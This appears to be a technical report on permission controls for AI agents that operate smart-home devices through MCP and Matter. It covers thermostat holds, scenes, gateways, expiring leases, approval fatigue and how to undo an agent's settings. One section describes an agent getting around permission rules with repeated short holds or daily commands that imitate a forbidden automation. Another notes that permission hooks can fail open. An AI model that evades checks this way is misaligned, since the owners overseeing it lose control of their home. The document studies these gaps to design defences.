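Developers can't use tools/resolve as a standard part of MCP yet. The proposal gained a sponsor and became a draft in February 2026. Later that month, after 18 days without activity, the sponsor received an automated request for an update. MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a group in April to study the hints, still lists the proposal as a draft. The charter also leaves open whether MCP should have hints that change between calls. MCP's *Key Changes*, which covers the July 2026 version, includes neither tools/resolve nor a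 new behaviour hint.

The next version is due on 30 March 2027. According to *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), proposals must be final two and a half months before a release, so the deadline is mid-January. The release rules also require older proposals to have the backing of a working group or the core maintainers before their next formal review. If SEP-1862 misses the January deadline, its next chance at a regular release is in September 2027.

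### Would an end condition qualify as a hint?

The maintainers are cautious about adding hints. In a March 2026 post, they suggest five questions for judging a proposal, the first being what a client would do differently because of the new hint. If nobody can name a difference, the hint probably doesn't belong in the protocol. The four existing hints pass this test. For example, a client can skip a confirmation for a read-only tool or retry an idempotent call.

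A tool description could also state when a setting ends. A client could then allow a hold that ends at 20:00, ask before setting one that stays until someone cancels it, and add every permanent change to a list for the owner.

Another question is whether a hint needs trust to be useful. Using a hint to skip a confirmation requires trust, because a dishonest server could describe a permanent hold as ending at 20:00. Using it to add a hold to the owner's list requires less trust, since the worst result is a wrong entry.

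The maintainers also distinguish hints from guarantees. If an owner needs to be sure that the heating returns to its schedule, the hub has to enforce the end time, regardless of the tool's hint.

Developers can already add extra fields to a tool definition, under a name they choose, without waiting for a new hint. Model Context Protocol recommends this for trying out ideas. A company that makes both the hub and the agent's client could add an end condition this way, but other companies' clients would ignore the field because they wouldn't be programmed to interpret it.

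### Home Assistant's tools for agents

Home Assistant offers tools to outside AI apps, and the owner chooses between the "Device control" and "Home Assistant" tool sets described earlier for those apps. Home Assistant's own assistant can also call tools from outside servers, such as a news service.

Hints that apply to a whole tool work poorly for Call action, the tool in the "Home Assistant" set that can perform any action. The same hints have to cover switching on a lamp, changing a thermostat's mode and creating a temporary scene. An honest developer has to choose the most cautious values, and a client that follows them may ask for confirmation so often that the owner stops reading the questions. SEP-1862 would help a lot because the server could distinguish the lamp from the scene, though it still couldn't distinguish a temporary hold from a permanent one.

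Even in the smaller "Device control" set, a tool that takes only a room and a temperature would leave the type of hold to the software behind it. If that software sends an ecobee an indefinite hold, the word "indefinite" will not appear anywhere in the tool call available to the model and the client.

Home Assistant's read-only option depends on how each tool is marked. GitHub's MCP server has a similar mode, which about 17% of users turn on, according to the maintainers' post. A read-only mode suits people who want an agent to look things up, but most people who connect an agent to their lamps want it to turn them on and off.

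Home Assistant also lets a model reply to a spoken request with a question before it acts, and the voice hardware then listens for the answer. Home Assistant gives the example of someone who says "It's dark". An agent asked for 21°C could ask "Just for this evening?", but it will only have a reason to ask if the tool's description states that the hold may last indefinitely.

### An Internet-Draft with a tier for each actuator

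Instead of labelling tools, a system can label devices. Jimenez (2026), in *Agentic AI Operation of Constrained RESTful Environments*, describes an agent that discovers small networked devices and controls them. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working document in the series run by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It dates from July 2026 and has no official standing as a standard. It sorts actuators, the devices that change something in the home, into three tiers:

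- **Autonomous:** the agent may act without asking. This tier is for comfort devices with "bounded and reversible" effects, such as lights, blinds and thermostats within safe limits. The device must enforce its own safety limits, and the system must log every action.
- **Confirmation-required:** the agent must ask before each action. Locks and alarms belong here, along with anything that has irreversible effects or affects physical safety.
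- **Restricted:** the agent doesn't get access to the device for the current request.

The draft's set_resource tool also reads each value back after writing it, then reports the previous value, the requested value, the observed value and whether the last two match. In the draft's example, a bedroom thermostat goes from 19°C to 22°C and the result is "converged": true. This is more reliable than relying on the model to check.

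Suppose the agent sets a permanent hold at 22°C on that thermostat. The thermostat is in the autonomous tier and 22°C is within its safe limits, so the agent doesn't have to ask for permission. The tool reads back 22°C and reports success. If the agent also writes On to the hold attribute, the tool reads back On. The hold passes both checks, and three weeks later the bedroom is still at 22°C every night.

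A permanent hold arguably isn't "bounded" and so doesn't belong in the autonomous tier. Household policy helps determine the tiers, so an owner could move the thermostat to the confirmation tier. But the tier applies to the whole thermostat, so the agent would then have to ask before every temperature change, including a two-hour hold. Matter's privileges, by contrast, separate a plain setpoint from a hold. The tiers are also too strict in some cases, because the agent needs confirmation to lock the front door at night.

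Jimenez acknowledges that reading a value back has limits and recommends a log detailed enough for someone to find and reverse mistakes. Including the previous value in each result would help them do this, although setting the temperature back to 19°C by hand doesn't cancel the hold.

The agent also has little chance of noticing the problem beforehand, because its summaries of device functions have no field for how long a change lasts. The system gives the model these one-line summaries when the agent starts. The thermostat's line lists its name, whether the agent can change it, the unit and the permitted range, 0 to 35°C. In tests, the summaries cut invalid tool calls from about one in three to fewer than one in 20.

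Later requests could also create permanent holds, because the agent keeps the code that carried out earlier ones. When a similar request comes up, the agent shows the user the old code and its predicted result for approval. If the code from January omitted an end time, a user who approves it in February without noticing the omission gets another permanent hold.

### The W3C's "safe" and "idempotent" flags

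The draft uses one format for device descriptions but mentions an alternative, Thing Descriptions, from the web standards body W3C. An action in a Thing Description can have two flags that resemble MCP's hints. "Safe" means the action doesn't change the device's internal state, and "idempotent" means repeating it with the same input gives the same result. Both flags default to false.

The word "safe" is easy to misread. Unlocking a door and switching on a lamp both count as unsafe, because both change a state. A permanent hold would be unsafe and idempotent, the same as switching on the lamp. The flags also apply only to actions, so a developer who represents StartUpOnOff as a property, meaning a value that clients can read and write, can't use them for it.

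### Do benchmarks penalise leftover settings?

Agents might learn to avoid lasting effects if tests penalized them for leaving any. Two recent benchmarks, SimuHome and *SMH-Bench* (2026), put agents in simulated homes and check the result. SimuHome showed that agents are worse at scheduling than at direct control. *SMH-Bench* comes from a team that includes the appliance maker Midea.

| | SimuHome | SMH-Bench |
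|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 600 | 1,100 |
| Simulated home | 17 device types modelled on Matter | Up to 135 devices |
| Models tested | 18 | 13 |
| A leading model | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, using tools |
| Its score on direct control | 86% | 94% for simple requests |
| Its score on delayed or automatic actions | 56% to 72%, depending on the type | 64% |

Both benchmarks also include questions about the home and vague requests such as "It feels too sticky here". Today's models are stronger than the ones tested, but each benchmark's criteria for passing matter more here than the scores.

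SimuHome compares the final state of the home with a goal. If the request is to turn on a living-room lamp at level 50, the goal is that the lamp is on and its level is 50. The agent must also look up the devices in the room first, so that it can't pass by guessing.

Suppose one agent sends only a brightness command, while another sends the same command and also writes 50 to OnLevel and On to StartUpOnOff. This could happen because Seo and colleagues included both attributes in the simulated lamps and gave agents a tool for writing attributes. Both agents pass, since both lamps are on at level 50. But the second agent's lamp will now go to that level every time it is turned on, and it will light up when power returns after a cut.

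SimuHome failed agents for delays of a few seconds, but it would pass an agent that permanently changed how a lamp behaves. GPT-4.1 sometimes added a fade of two or three seconds when it should have changed a lamp immediately, and the simulator checked the brightness before the fade had finished. When Seo and colleagues allowed three more seconds, the model's score on vague requests rose from 44% to 62%.

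SimuHome can't test the other main families of commands because its thermostats have a setpoint and a mode but no holds, and it has no scenes or bindings.

The written rules in *SMH-Bench* go further. They require that devices outside the request stay exactly as they were, so an agent that turns on a hall lamp while setting the kitchen lights should fail. But this rule doesn't cover the device that the person asked about, which is usually where a leftover setting is. The pass conditions printed in the paper check only the requested values. For a request to turn on the kitchen lights at 70%, they check that each light is on and at 70%. The team didn't release its code with the paper, so outsiders couldn't check whether the software tests anything else.

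The paper's sample list of device attributes includes brightness, target temperature and fan speed, but no holds or power-on settings. An agent in a home with only those attributes would have few ways to leave a hidden setting behind.

Some SMH-Bench tasks test whether an agent can undo its own change. In one, the user has changed the direction of a bedroom fan, then says to leave that room alone and turn on the fan in the boy's room instead. To pass, the agent must turn on the second fan and return the first to its earlier direction. Because the user asks for this, the task doesn't show whether an agent would restore a setting without being asked.

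Either benchmark could test for leftover settings without a new simulator. SMH-Bench already compares the home before and after a tool-using agent acts, so it could fail the agent for any stored value that changed without a request. SimuHome can speed up time, so if its developers added holds and a schedule, it could run past 23:30 and check whether the bedroom cools down.

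## Writing permission rules based on lasting effects

Neither Matter's privileges nor MCP's hints show when an effect ends, so a household that wants its agent's permissions to depend on lasting effects needs its own rules. Software between the agent and the device can apply them. For each call, it takes four steps:

1. Classify the call from its arguments and the device's current state.
2. If the effect would be open-ended only because the call gives no end, send a form that does end, where the device offers one.
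3. Check separately how much harm the call could do.
4. Allow the call, ask the owner or refuse.

The first step requires the device's state because the same message can have different effects on different devices. For example, StoreScene with group 1 and scene 5 adds a new scene to one lamp but overwrites an existing scene, "Film", on another.

The harm check is separate because a class describes how an effect ends, not what it can damage. Switching off a freezer's plug is state-only, but it can spoil the food. A lamp's fade time is dormant and can stay wrong for a year without hurting anyone. Since a plug can't identify the appliance it powers, the owner has to list the calls that could cause harm. Three levels are enough: "forbidden" for the freezer's Off, "high" for heaters, locks and garden valves, and "low" for everything else.

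At low severity, each class has its own rule:

- **State-only:** allow.
- **Self-ending:** allow if the effect ends within a limit the household has chosen, such as four hours. Otherwise ask.
- **Open-ended:** send a bounded form if the call gives no end and the device has such a form. Otherwise ask.
- **Dormant:** ask, because nobody will notice the change when it happens.
- **Delegating:** ask, and name the device or person that will be able to act.
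- **Unknown:** ask.

At high severity the software asks whatever the class, and refuses if the class is unknown. In pseudocode:

```
decide(call, device):
    severity = owner_list(call, device)
    if severity is forbidden: return REFUSE

    effects = classify(call, state(device))
    if effects are unknown:
        if severity is high: return REFUSE
        return ASK

    if an effect is open-ended and call gives no end
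       and device has a bounded form:
        call = bounded_form(call)
        effects = classify(call, state(device))

    if severity is high: return ASK
    if any effect is open-ended, dormant or delegating: return ASK
    if any effect lasts longer than household_limit: return ASK
    return ALLOW call
```

A single lasting effect is enough to trigger a permission prompt. OffWithEffect triggers one, for example, because it may save a global scene as well as turn off the lamp. If nothing in the home recalls the global scene, the owner can list that effect as an exception.

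A call is unknown if nobody has tested it, or if the device's firmware has changed since the test. Asking before an unknown call follows the same reasoning as MCP's worst-case defaults for missing hints.

### Sending a form that ends

ecobee's setHold is the clearest candidate for a rewrite. If a call has no holdType, the software adds nextTransition, and the hold ends at the next schedule step. If the call contains the word "indefinite", the software asks instead, because somebody may have meant it. When the next step is only ten minutes away, holdHours with a value of two is probably closer to what the person wanted.

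Rewriting a command can also prevent the agent from doing what the user asked. Suppose the parents of a newborn say, "Keep the nursery at 70°F from now on." The agent sends setHold without a hold type, because ecobee's default is indefinite and that is what the parents want. The software adds the type nextTransition. The thermostat returns a success code, and the agent reports that the nursery will stay at 70°F, but the hold ends at 23:30 and the schedule lowers the setting to 62°F.

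The software can't prevent this by checking the call, because a careless agent would send the same one. But it can include the real end time in its reply, so the agent can tell the parents that the hold ends at 23:30 and ask whether they want a permanent one. For a room where a cold night could be dangerous, the owner should turn off rewriting and have the software ask instead.

Many calls have no version that expires on its own. A lamp's power-on setting, a calibration offset and a binding all stay until someone changes them. The software could schedule a write to restore the old value, but that works only if it is still running at the scheduled time. The agent should therefore ask the user before making these calls.

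### Separate tools, a checked argument or a gateway

A developer can put the rules in three places.

The hub can offer **separate tools** for temporary and permanent holds, as IFTTT does, and the owner can give the agent only the tool for temporary holds. No software then has to inspect the arguments. This suits a small set of handwritten tools, like the one in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026). They built their tools on one of Home Assistant's programming interfaces and wrote notes on each tool for the model. They rejected Home Assistant's narrower interface for language models because it excludes administrative tasks.

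Separate tools don't restrict the agent if it also has a general tool such as Call action, which can still set the permanent hold. They also don't account for a device's state by themselves, so a tool named "store new scene" is safe only if its code first checks that the scene number is free.

**One tool with a checked argument.** The hub keeps a single set_hold tool and checks the number of minutes before acting. Research systems already work at this level of detail. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 systems that let users set permissions for agents. One of them, Progent, has structured rules and lets the user choose among three responses when a call breaks a rule.

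This option fails if the check looks for forbidden values, because it won't catch a call that omits the argument or uses a hold type ecobee adds later. A list of permitted values avoids both problems. But the developer has to write a check for each tool, and another company's tool may not come with one.

A **gateway** is a separate program that receives every call the agent makes to any tool and can pass it on, change it or stop it. AWS's *Types of interceptors* describes a gateway product that runs the customer's own code before a call reaches its target. A talk at MCP Dev Summit North America (2026) presented SEP-1763, a proposal to make such checks a standard part of MCP. In its slides, Bloomberg (2026) divides them into validators, which check a call, and mutators, which change it.

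Of the three, only a gateway can rewrite calls to tools its owner didn't build, so a rewrite like the nursery's is most likely to go wrong there. A gateway doesn't affect calls that bypass it, such as those an agent sends through ecobee's cloud if it also has access to that.

The check can also fail open, meaning calls go through when it breaks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users run a script called a hook before each tool call. The hook receives the full arguments and can block the call. But according to Anthropic's documentation, if the hook crashes, the call normally goes ahead unless the user has set failures to block it. A household can test its gateway by shutting down the checking program, having the agent request a permanent hold, and confirming that the thermostat doesn't change.

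### Authorisations that expire in HearthNet

A different idea is to give the agent permission for only a short time. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HearthNet*, describe a home in which several agents share the work. A root agent takes requests and passes tasks to manager agents, which control the devices. Before each change, the manager needs a lease, a short-lived authorisation from the root agent. The lease contains:

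- the manager's identity
- the device
- the operation and the permitted range of its parameters
- the versions of the home's recorded state and of the policy on which the root agent based its decision
- an expiry time
- a reason that people can read later

The software that controls each device rejects a command if its lease is missing, expired or out of scope, or if the recorded state has since changed. In the live tests, HearthNet rejected all five commands based on outdated state and all five with expired or invalid leases, and made no false rejections. These counts are very small and come from one test home with four agents and about ten devices. Zhan and colleagues also assumed that agents might crash but wouldn't cheat.

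Checking for outdated state would help with scenes. Suppose an agent finds scene 5 free, but someone saves "Film" there a second later. The agent's StoreScene command would then be based on old information, and HearthNet would reject it if its record included the new scene.

A command's effect can outlast the lease that allowed it. Suppose a lease that runs from 18:00 to 18:01 lets a manager send setHold without a type. The manager sends it at 18:00, and the thermostat stores an indefinite hold. At 18:01 the lease expires and the manager can't send another command, but the hold stays in place because the thermostat has no link to the lease. The manager can't cancel the hold without a new lease, because cancelling is also a change.

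The lease therefore needs to limit both when the agent may send the command and how long the result may last. HearthNet's format can express both limits, since the permitted range of parameters could require nextTransition or a maximum number of hours.

### Ten calls under three rules

The table applies three rules to ten calls. Under "Every write", the agent asks before any change. "Actuator type" follows the tiers in the Internet-Draft by Jimenez, so the agent controls lamps, fans and thermostats freely but asks before controlling locks. "Effect and severity" is the procedure above. In these examples, the scene recall affects only lamps, and nobody has asked for a permanent hold.

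| Call | Class | Severity | Every write | Actuator type | Effect and severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the lights | State-only | Low | Ask | Allow | Allow |
| Dim a lamp | State-only | Low | Ask | Allow | Allow |
| setHold without a type | Open-ended | Low | Ask | Missed | Rewrite, then allow |
| setHold to the next transition | State-only, because the next schedule step replaces it | Low | Ask | Allow | Allow |
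| Recall a scene | State-only | Low | Ask | Allow | Allow |
| Overwrite a scene | Dormant | Low | Ask | Missed | Ask |
| Run the fan for 30 minutes | Self-ending | Low | Ask | Allow | Allow |
| Set a lamp to turn on after power cuts | Dormant | Low | Ask | Missed | Ask |
| Lock the door | State-only | High | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Bind a switch to a lamp | Delegating | Low | Ask | Missed | Ask |
| **Total** | | | 10 prompts | 1 prompt, 4 missed | 4 prompts, 1 rewrite, none missed |

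"Missed" means the agent leaves an effect with no end time and the owner is not asked about it. The fan's timer is a lasting effect too, but it ends by itself after half an hour.

The ten calls are illustrative and include far more unusual ones than a normal evening would. An agent that mostly switches lamps would rarely have to ask under the effect rule, but if it had to ask on every write, it would still prompt the user ten times for ten calls.

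The number of prompts also depends on the owner's severity list. Locking the door is rated "high" here because it could shut out someone who has gone into the garden without a key. An owner who wants the agent to lock up at night without asking can change that entry, which leaves three prompts.

### Approval fatigue

Ten prompts would catch everything if people read them all, but they often don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so Anthropic also showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in place of one prompt during a coding session. Only 13.6% rejected it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

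Anthropic was arguing for its own alternative, an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. But the decline over a session fits other evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a prompt might show a command to run a script but not what the script would do to the user's files. A lamp's owner would find "Write 1 to StartUpOnOff" just as hard to judge.

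An automated reviewer may not solve this problem in a home. Anthropic announced in October that its reviewer would become the default in most Claude apps. In Claude Code, the reviewer checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A permanent hold is none of these, so a home reviewer that checked for the same things would probably allow it.

Software also shouldn't stop asking for approval just because an owner has approved the same kind of command repeatedly, such as five scene overwrites in a row. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and time pressure instead of growing trust.

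### A prompt that names the end condition

If the agent sends setHold with "indefinite", the software could show this:

> You asked: "Make it warmer in here."
>
> The agent wants to hold the bedroom at 70°F **until someone cancels it**. The schedule would otherwise lower it to 62°F at 23:30 every night.
>
> To undo this later, resume the schedule in the ecobee app.
>
> Hold until 23:30 / Hold until cancelled / Don't change

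The prompt repeats the owner's words to show that nobody asked for a permanent hold. It also offers a temporary hold, so the owner can refuse the permanent one and still get heat.

A study of office tasks gives some support for this design. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Participants approved 55.0% of the bad requests when they saw a conventional prompt, but 24.2% when the prompt quoted the instructions, showed the exact action and stated its consequence. With the more detailed prompt, they also approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests, 85.8% compared with 91.7%.

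Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain log with the same facts reduced bad approvals to 32.5%. The further drop to 24.2% could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people. For a hold, the end time is probably the most important fact to add.

The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the better, more detailed one. At those speeds, ten conventional prompts take about 160 seconds and four detailed ones about 130, so the effect rule saves the owner little time. Its main advantage is that the owner spends that time on calls with lasting effects.

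Hossain and colleagues also recommend repeating the check if the call's arguments change after the review. If the owner approves a hold until 23:30, the software has to send exactly that call.

### When people choose "ask" for everything

The strongest evidence against a system like this comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the experiment, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

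The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. These participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When a prompt about overreach appeared, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each request individually. Yan's data doesn't establish why, but people may have trusted a request more because it had come through their own rules.

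Rules about lasting effects could have the same weakness, although none of Yan's actions involved home devices. An owner can reduce the risk by deciding more cases in advance. The effect rule already does this for six of the ten calls, allowing five and rewriting one. The owner could also choose to refuse some of the remaining four. For example, most households have little reason to let an agent create bindings, and the owner can still create one personally in the rare case that someone needs it.

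### Permissions for each capability

A system this detailed makes sense only if people want different permissions for different functions of one device. *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) found that they do. Its 425 participants answered questions about who, from a spouse to a neighbour, should be able to use 22 capabilities, such as switching a light or deleting a lock's records.

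Answers varied widely between functions of the same device. For a smart lock, an average of 25.6% of respondents would never let the other person answer the door, while 76.8% would never let them delete the lock's records. He and colleagues also write that a babysitter who unlocks the door once from inside poses much less risk than one who creates a lasting rule to unlock it whenever someone rings. Among respondents who would never let a neighbour create rules for the lock, 92.9% said that mistakenly allowing this would be a major inconvenience.

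The study is eight years old, and its participants judged imagined situations involving people, not AI agents. Of the eight circumstances participants considered, the device's current state mattered least, with only 23.7% on average saying it should affect permission. Yet that state determines whether StoreScene adds a scene or destroys one. The finding suggests that most owners probably wouldn't think to include the device's state in a rule, so the software has to check it.

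### Repeated commands that imitate a rule

An agent can get around these rules without any single call breaking them. If it isn't allowed to create an automation that turns on the porch light at sunset, it can send the On command every day at sunset. If it isn't allowed to set a permanent hold, it can send a new two-hour hold every two hours. Jimenez describes an agent designed to work this way, which watches the sensors and corrects the temperature whenever a room leaves the owner's comfort range.

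This is a real gap, but unlike a stored setting, the imitation stops when the agent does. If the owner shuts down the agent on Monday, the porch light stays off that evening and the last hold ends within two hours, whereas a lamp's power-on setting would remain.

While the agent is running, though, an endless series of short holds heats the house as much as a permanent one. A check that looks at one call at a time can't detect that the series is endless. Hossain and colleagues measured a similar problem with a monitor for office agents. The monitor detected 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 20% when they removed its memory of those steps.

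The software therefore needs to add up the duration of repeated effects. Suppose the household limit is four hours and the agent sends two-hour holds at 18:00, 20:00 and 22:00. The third hold would extend the total to six hours, counting from 18:00, so the software asks for approval. It has to count all holds on the same device and setting together, even if their values differ. Otherwise, an agent could avoid the limit by alternating between 70°F and 71°F.

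For the porch light, the software could look for the same command at about the same time on several days and then ask whether the owner wants an automation. If the owner says yes, the hub stores a rule that the owner can see and delete. The software will sometimes ask needlessly, because it receives only the agent's calls, and the owner may have asked for the light each evening.

### The work of labelling

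The procedure depends on someone recording what each call leaves behind. That is a lot of work for a household with 40 devices, and developers may not do it either, since many omit even the four simple hints in the Model Context Protocol.

The work doesn't grow with every device, however, because twelve identical lamps need only one set of records. For Matter lamps, 17 labels cover every command and writable attribute in the On/Off and Scenes Management clusters, whoever made the lamp, as long as the version and optional features match. A hub's developers could write those labels once for all their users. A household also needs labels only for the calls its agent uses, because the software prompts the user about any others.

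Language models can help label tools by their consequences. In a separate test, Yan had a model label 100 unfamiliar tools using only their names, descriptions and parameters. The model's main label matched the human reviewers' for 90% of the tools, but its full set of labels matched for only 69%. Yan then simulated a ban on each type of action, and the bans missed about 14% of the tools they should have covered. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11% but raised the share of harmless tools that triggered a prompt or a block from 4% to 7%.

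A stronger model would probably do better, but it can't find information that a description leaves out. For example, the StoreScene summary in Matter.js doesn't mention overwriting. Yan's labels also apply to a whole tool regardless of its arguments, as MCP's hints do.

The owner or developer can save effort by checking only some of the model's labels, and the bench test is most worthwhile for calls that the rules would allow without asking. If the model wrongly labels a dormant call as state-only, the agent changes the setting and nobody finds out. A harmless call wrongly labeled as dormant leads to an unnecessary prompt, and the owner can correct the label then.

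## Undoing lasting effects and ending an agent's access

A household that stops using an agent usually deletes its account or token. The hub then rejects the agent's commands, but the settings the agent has already stored stay in force, because a device checks the sender's rights only when a command arrives. For example, when power returns to a plug, the plug reads StartUpOnOff and acts on it, and that attribute doesn't record who wrote the value or whether the writer still has access. Undoing the agent's settings is therefore a separate job from ending its access, and how much there is to undo depends on how the agent was connected.

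### Removing the agent's own fabric

Suppose the agent has its own Matter controller, and the owner has added the hall lamp to the agent's fabric as well as the hub's. To remove the agent, the hub sends the lamp a RemoveFabric command with the number of the agent's fabric. According to Matter.js' *Input to the OperationalCredentials removeFabric command*, which reproduces Matter 1.3, the lamp then irrevocably deletes the data that belongs to that fabric alone, including its access entries, bindings, group keys and certificates. That passage doesn't mention scenes, but Matter.js describes every entry in the scene table as belonging to one fabric, so the agent's scenes should be deleted too.

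Power-on behaviour, switch-on brightness, thermostat setpoints, holds, limits and calibration offsets remain after the agent's fabric is removed, because the device has one value of each for all its fabrics. If the agent set StartUpOnOff to On, the lamp will still light up after the next power cut, even though it no longer holds any data from the agent's fabric.

Deleting a scene doesn't reverse an earlier recall either. If the agent turned a thermostat off by recalling its own "Away" scene, removing the fabric deletes the scene but leaves the heating off.

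RemoveFabric works on one device at a time. If the owner removes the agent's fabric from the lamp but forgets a wall switch that the agent bound to it, the switch keeps its half of the binding. If the household has come to rely on that switch, the owner should create the same link on the hub's fabric before removing the agent's fabric.

Under the Matter 1.5.1 rules, as Matter.js gives them, a hub must get the user's explicit consent before it removes a fabric it doesn't control, and should show the user as much as possible about that fabric. The fabric's name may not be enough, because its own administrator chose it. The hub should also close any open commissioning window, a period in which the device accepts new controllers, both before and after the removal. Otherwise a malicious controller could use the window to add itself again.

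If the agent's fabric is the only one left on the device, removing it must cause the device to delete all Matter-related data created since its set-up. Some products may still keep settings. Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter fabric removal* lists five ready-made reactions to the removal of the last fabric that a developer can choose from, and four of them keep the application's own stored data. A tester can check whether the power-on setting is kept by changing StartUpOnOff, removing the last fabric, adding the device again and reading the value.

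### When the agent used the hub's identity

Most agents reach devices through the hub. When an agent does, deleting its account changes nothing on the devices. The agent's scenes, bindings and access entries belong to the hub's fabric, along with the owner's. Removing that fabric would delete both sets and disconnect the device from the hub.

The devices can't separate the two sets. In the Connectivity Standards Alliance's core specification, a "subject" is the sender that an access entry names, and one passage is headed "Subjects do not correspond to users". A device that records an action's source has to record the sender it authenticated, which here is the hub.

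An agent can also be a separate controller on the hub's fabric, with its own access entry. To end the agent's access, the owner has to delete the whole entry. Removing only the agent's number could leave the entry with no senders, and an entry with no senders gives its rights to every controller on the fabric. For this reason, the Alliance advises against removing senders one by one.

Some access entries name a tag that several controllers share. An administrator can end an agent's access through these entries by raising the tag's version number in them and giving the other controllers certificates with the new version. The agent's certificate still has the old version, so it no longer matches the entries.

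Matter 1.6's Joint Fabric, which several controllers administer together, makes it easier to remove one of them. According to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*, owners can remove an administrator independently of the devices. The fabric continues after the removal, so whatever that administrator stored on the devices presumably stays.

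| How the agent was connected | How the owner ends its access | Its scenes and bindings | Device-wide settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own fabric | RemoveFabric on each device | Deleted | Remain |
| Its own controller on the hub's fabric | Deleting its access entry on each device | Remain | Remain |
| An administrator on a Joint Fabric | Removing the administrator | Probably remain | Remain |
| The hub's identity | Deleting its account in the hub | Remain | Remain |

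### A record for every lasting effect

Because devices don't store who asked for a change, the software that applies the permission rules has to. For every call with a lasting effect, it can keep the time and six other fields:

| Field | Thermostat hold | Power-on setting | Overwritten scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Bedroom ecobee | Hall lamp | Living-room lamp |
| Earlier value | No hold | Off | "Film": 20%, 4,000 ms |
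| New value | 70°F | On | "Film": 100%, 4,000 ms |
| End condition | Someone cancels it | Someone writes the old value back | Someone writes the old entry back |
| Requester | Agent, after a guest asked for more heat | Agent, after the owner asked for light after power cuts | Agent, after the owner asked it to remember the light for reading |
| Undo call | resumeProgram, if this hold is on top of the stack | Write Off to StartUpOnOff | AddScene with the old entry |

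The software has to read the earlier value before it sends the call, since most devices overwrite it. If the read fails, the software should postpone the call. It should also read any settings that the call may change indirectly. For example, raising a thermostat's heating setpoint can also raise the cooling setpoint, and the software should record that change on a separate line.

The record belongs in the hub or the gateway, because the owner may delete a record kept in the agent's software when deleting the agent. Some Matter devices can hold a small part of the record, because they let administrators attach notes to the access list. The Alliance's core specification mentions audit information as one use for these notes. But support is optional and Matter.js guarantees only one note per fabric, so a note could record who requested a binding's access entry but not a whole home's history.

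### Undoing a change after someone else has made another

The columns on the right show what a thermostat with no active schedule and no hold reports about its last setpoint change, if it has the optional attributes for this.

| Time | Event | Setpoint | Size of last change | Source of last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 17:59 | The software reads the setpoint | 19°C | Unknown | Unknown |
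| Monday 18:00 | The agent sets 22°C | 22°C | +3°C | External |
| Monday 20:30 | A resident turns it down at the thermostat | 20°C | −2°C | Manual |
| Tuesday 09:00 | The owner deletes the agent's account | 20°C | −2°C | Manual |

A program that restores every earlier value would now write 19°C. The agent's 22°C is already gone, so this would undo only the resident's choice. The thermostat would then report an external change of −1°C instead of the resident's manual change.

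After 20:30, nobody could find the original 19°C setting without the record. The thermostat's report only lets someone calculate the previous setting, 20 − (−2) = 22°C, which the agent set.

A safer undo reads the current value first and compares it with the record:

- **Still 22°C:** write 19°C.
- **Already 19°C:** close the record.
- **Any other value:** leave it alone and note that a later change replaced the agent's.

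In the example the setpoint is 20°C, so the program changes nothing.

This comparison can fail if the resident turns the thermostat down to 20°C and later back up to 22°C. The value then matches the one the agent set, even though the resident chose it. The thermostat's timestamp will show a later change than the one in the record, so the program should ask before undoing the setting. Matter lamps have no such timestamp for StartUpOnOff, so the hub has to log changes as they happen or ask before undoing anything important.

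If the agent changed the same setting twice, the program should undo the later change first. Suppose the agent raised a temperature setting from 19°C to 22°C and then to 24°C. If the program started with the older record, it would find the setting at 24°C instead of 22°C and wrongly treat the difference as a change made by someone else.

Holds need a separate decision. If the thermostat had a schedule and the agent had also turned on a Matter hold with no duration, the schedule would stay suspended and the resident's 20°C would remain. Cancelling the hold would let the next schedule step replace the 20°C. The resident may have wanted 20°C only for that evening or for the whole winter, so the program should ask them whether to cancel the hold.

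Restoring a list takes more care than restoring a single value. If the owner has added a binding to a switch since the agent added one, writing back the old list deletes the owner's binding too. The program should read the current list, remove the agent's entry and write back the rest.

All of this should happen after the agent has lost its access. An agent that keeps correcting the temperature would otherwise set 22°C again a minute later. The program also has to check for stored commands, such as a retained message on a broker, that could repeat the change.

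### What SetpointChangeSource can identify

The "source" column comes from the attribute SetpointChangeSource. Matter.js defines Manual as a change a user makes at the thermostat, Schedule as one from its internal programme, and External as one from outside the thermostat, such as an attribute write or a utility's demand-response command.

Manual is the most useful value because it rules out a command that an agent sent over the network. External doesn't show that the agent made a change, because if the resident had chosen 20°C in an app, the thermostat would have reported External for both changes.

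A reported source of Schedule doesn't rule out the agent either. If the agent activates the "Away" schedule on Friday, the thermostat lowers the setpoint at the schedule's next step and reports Schedule as the source, although the agent caused the change.

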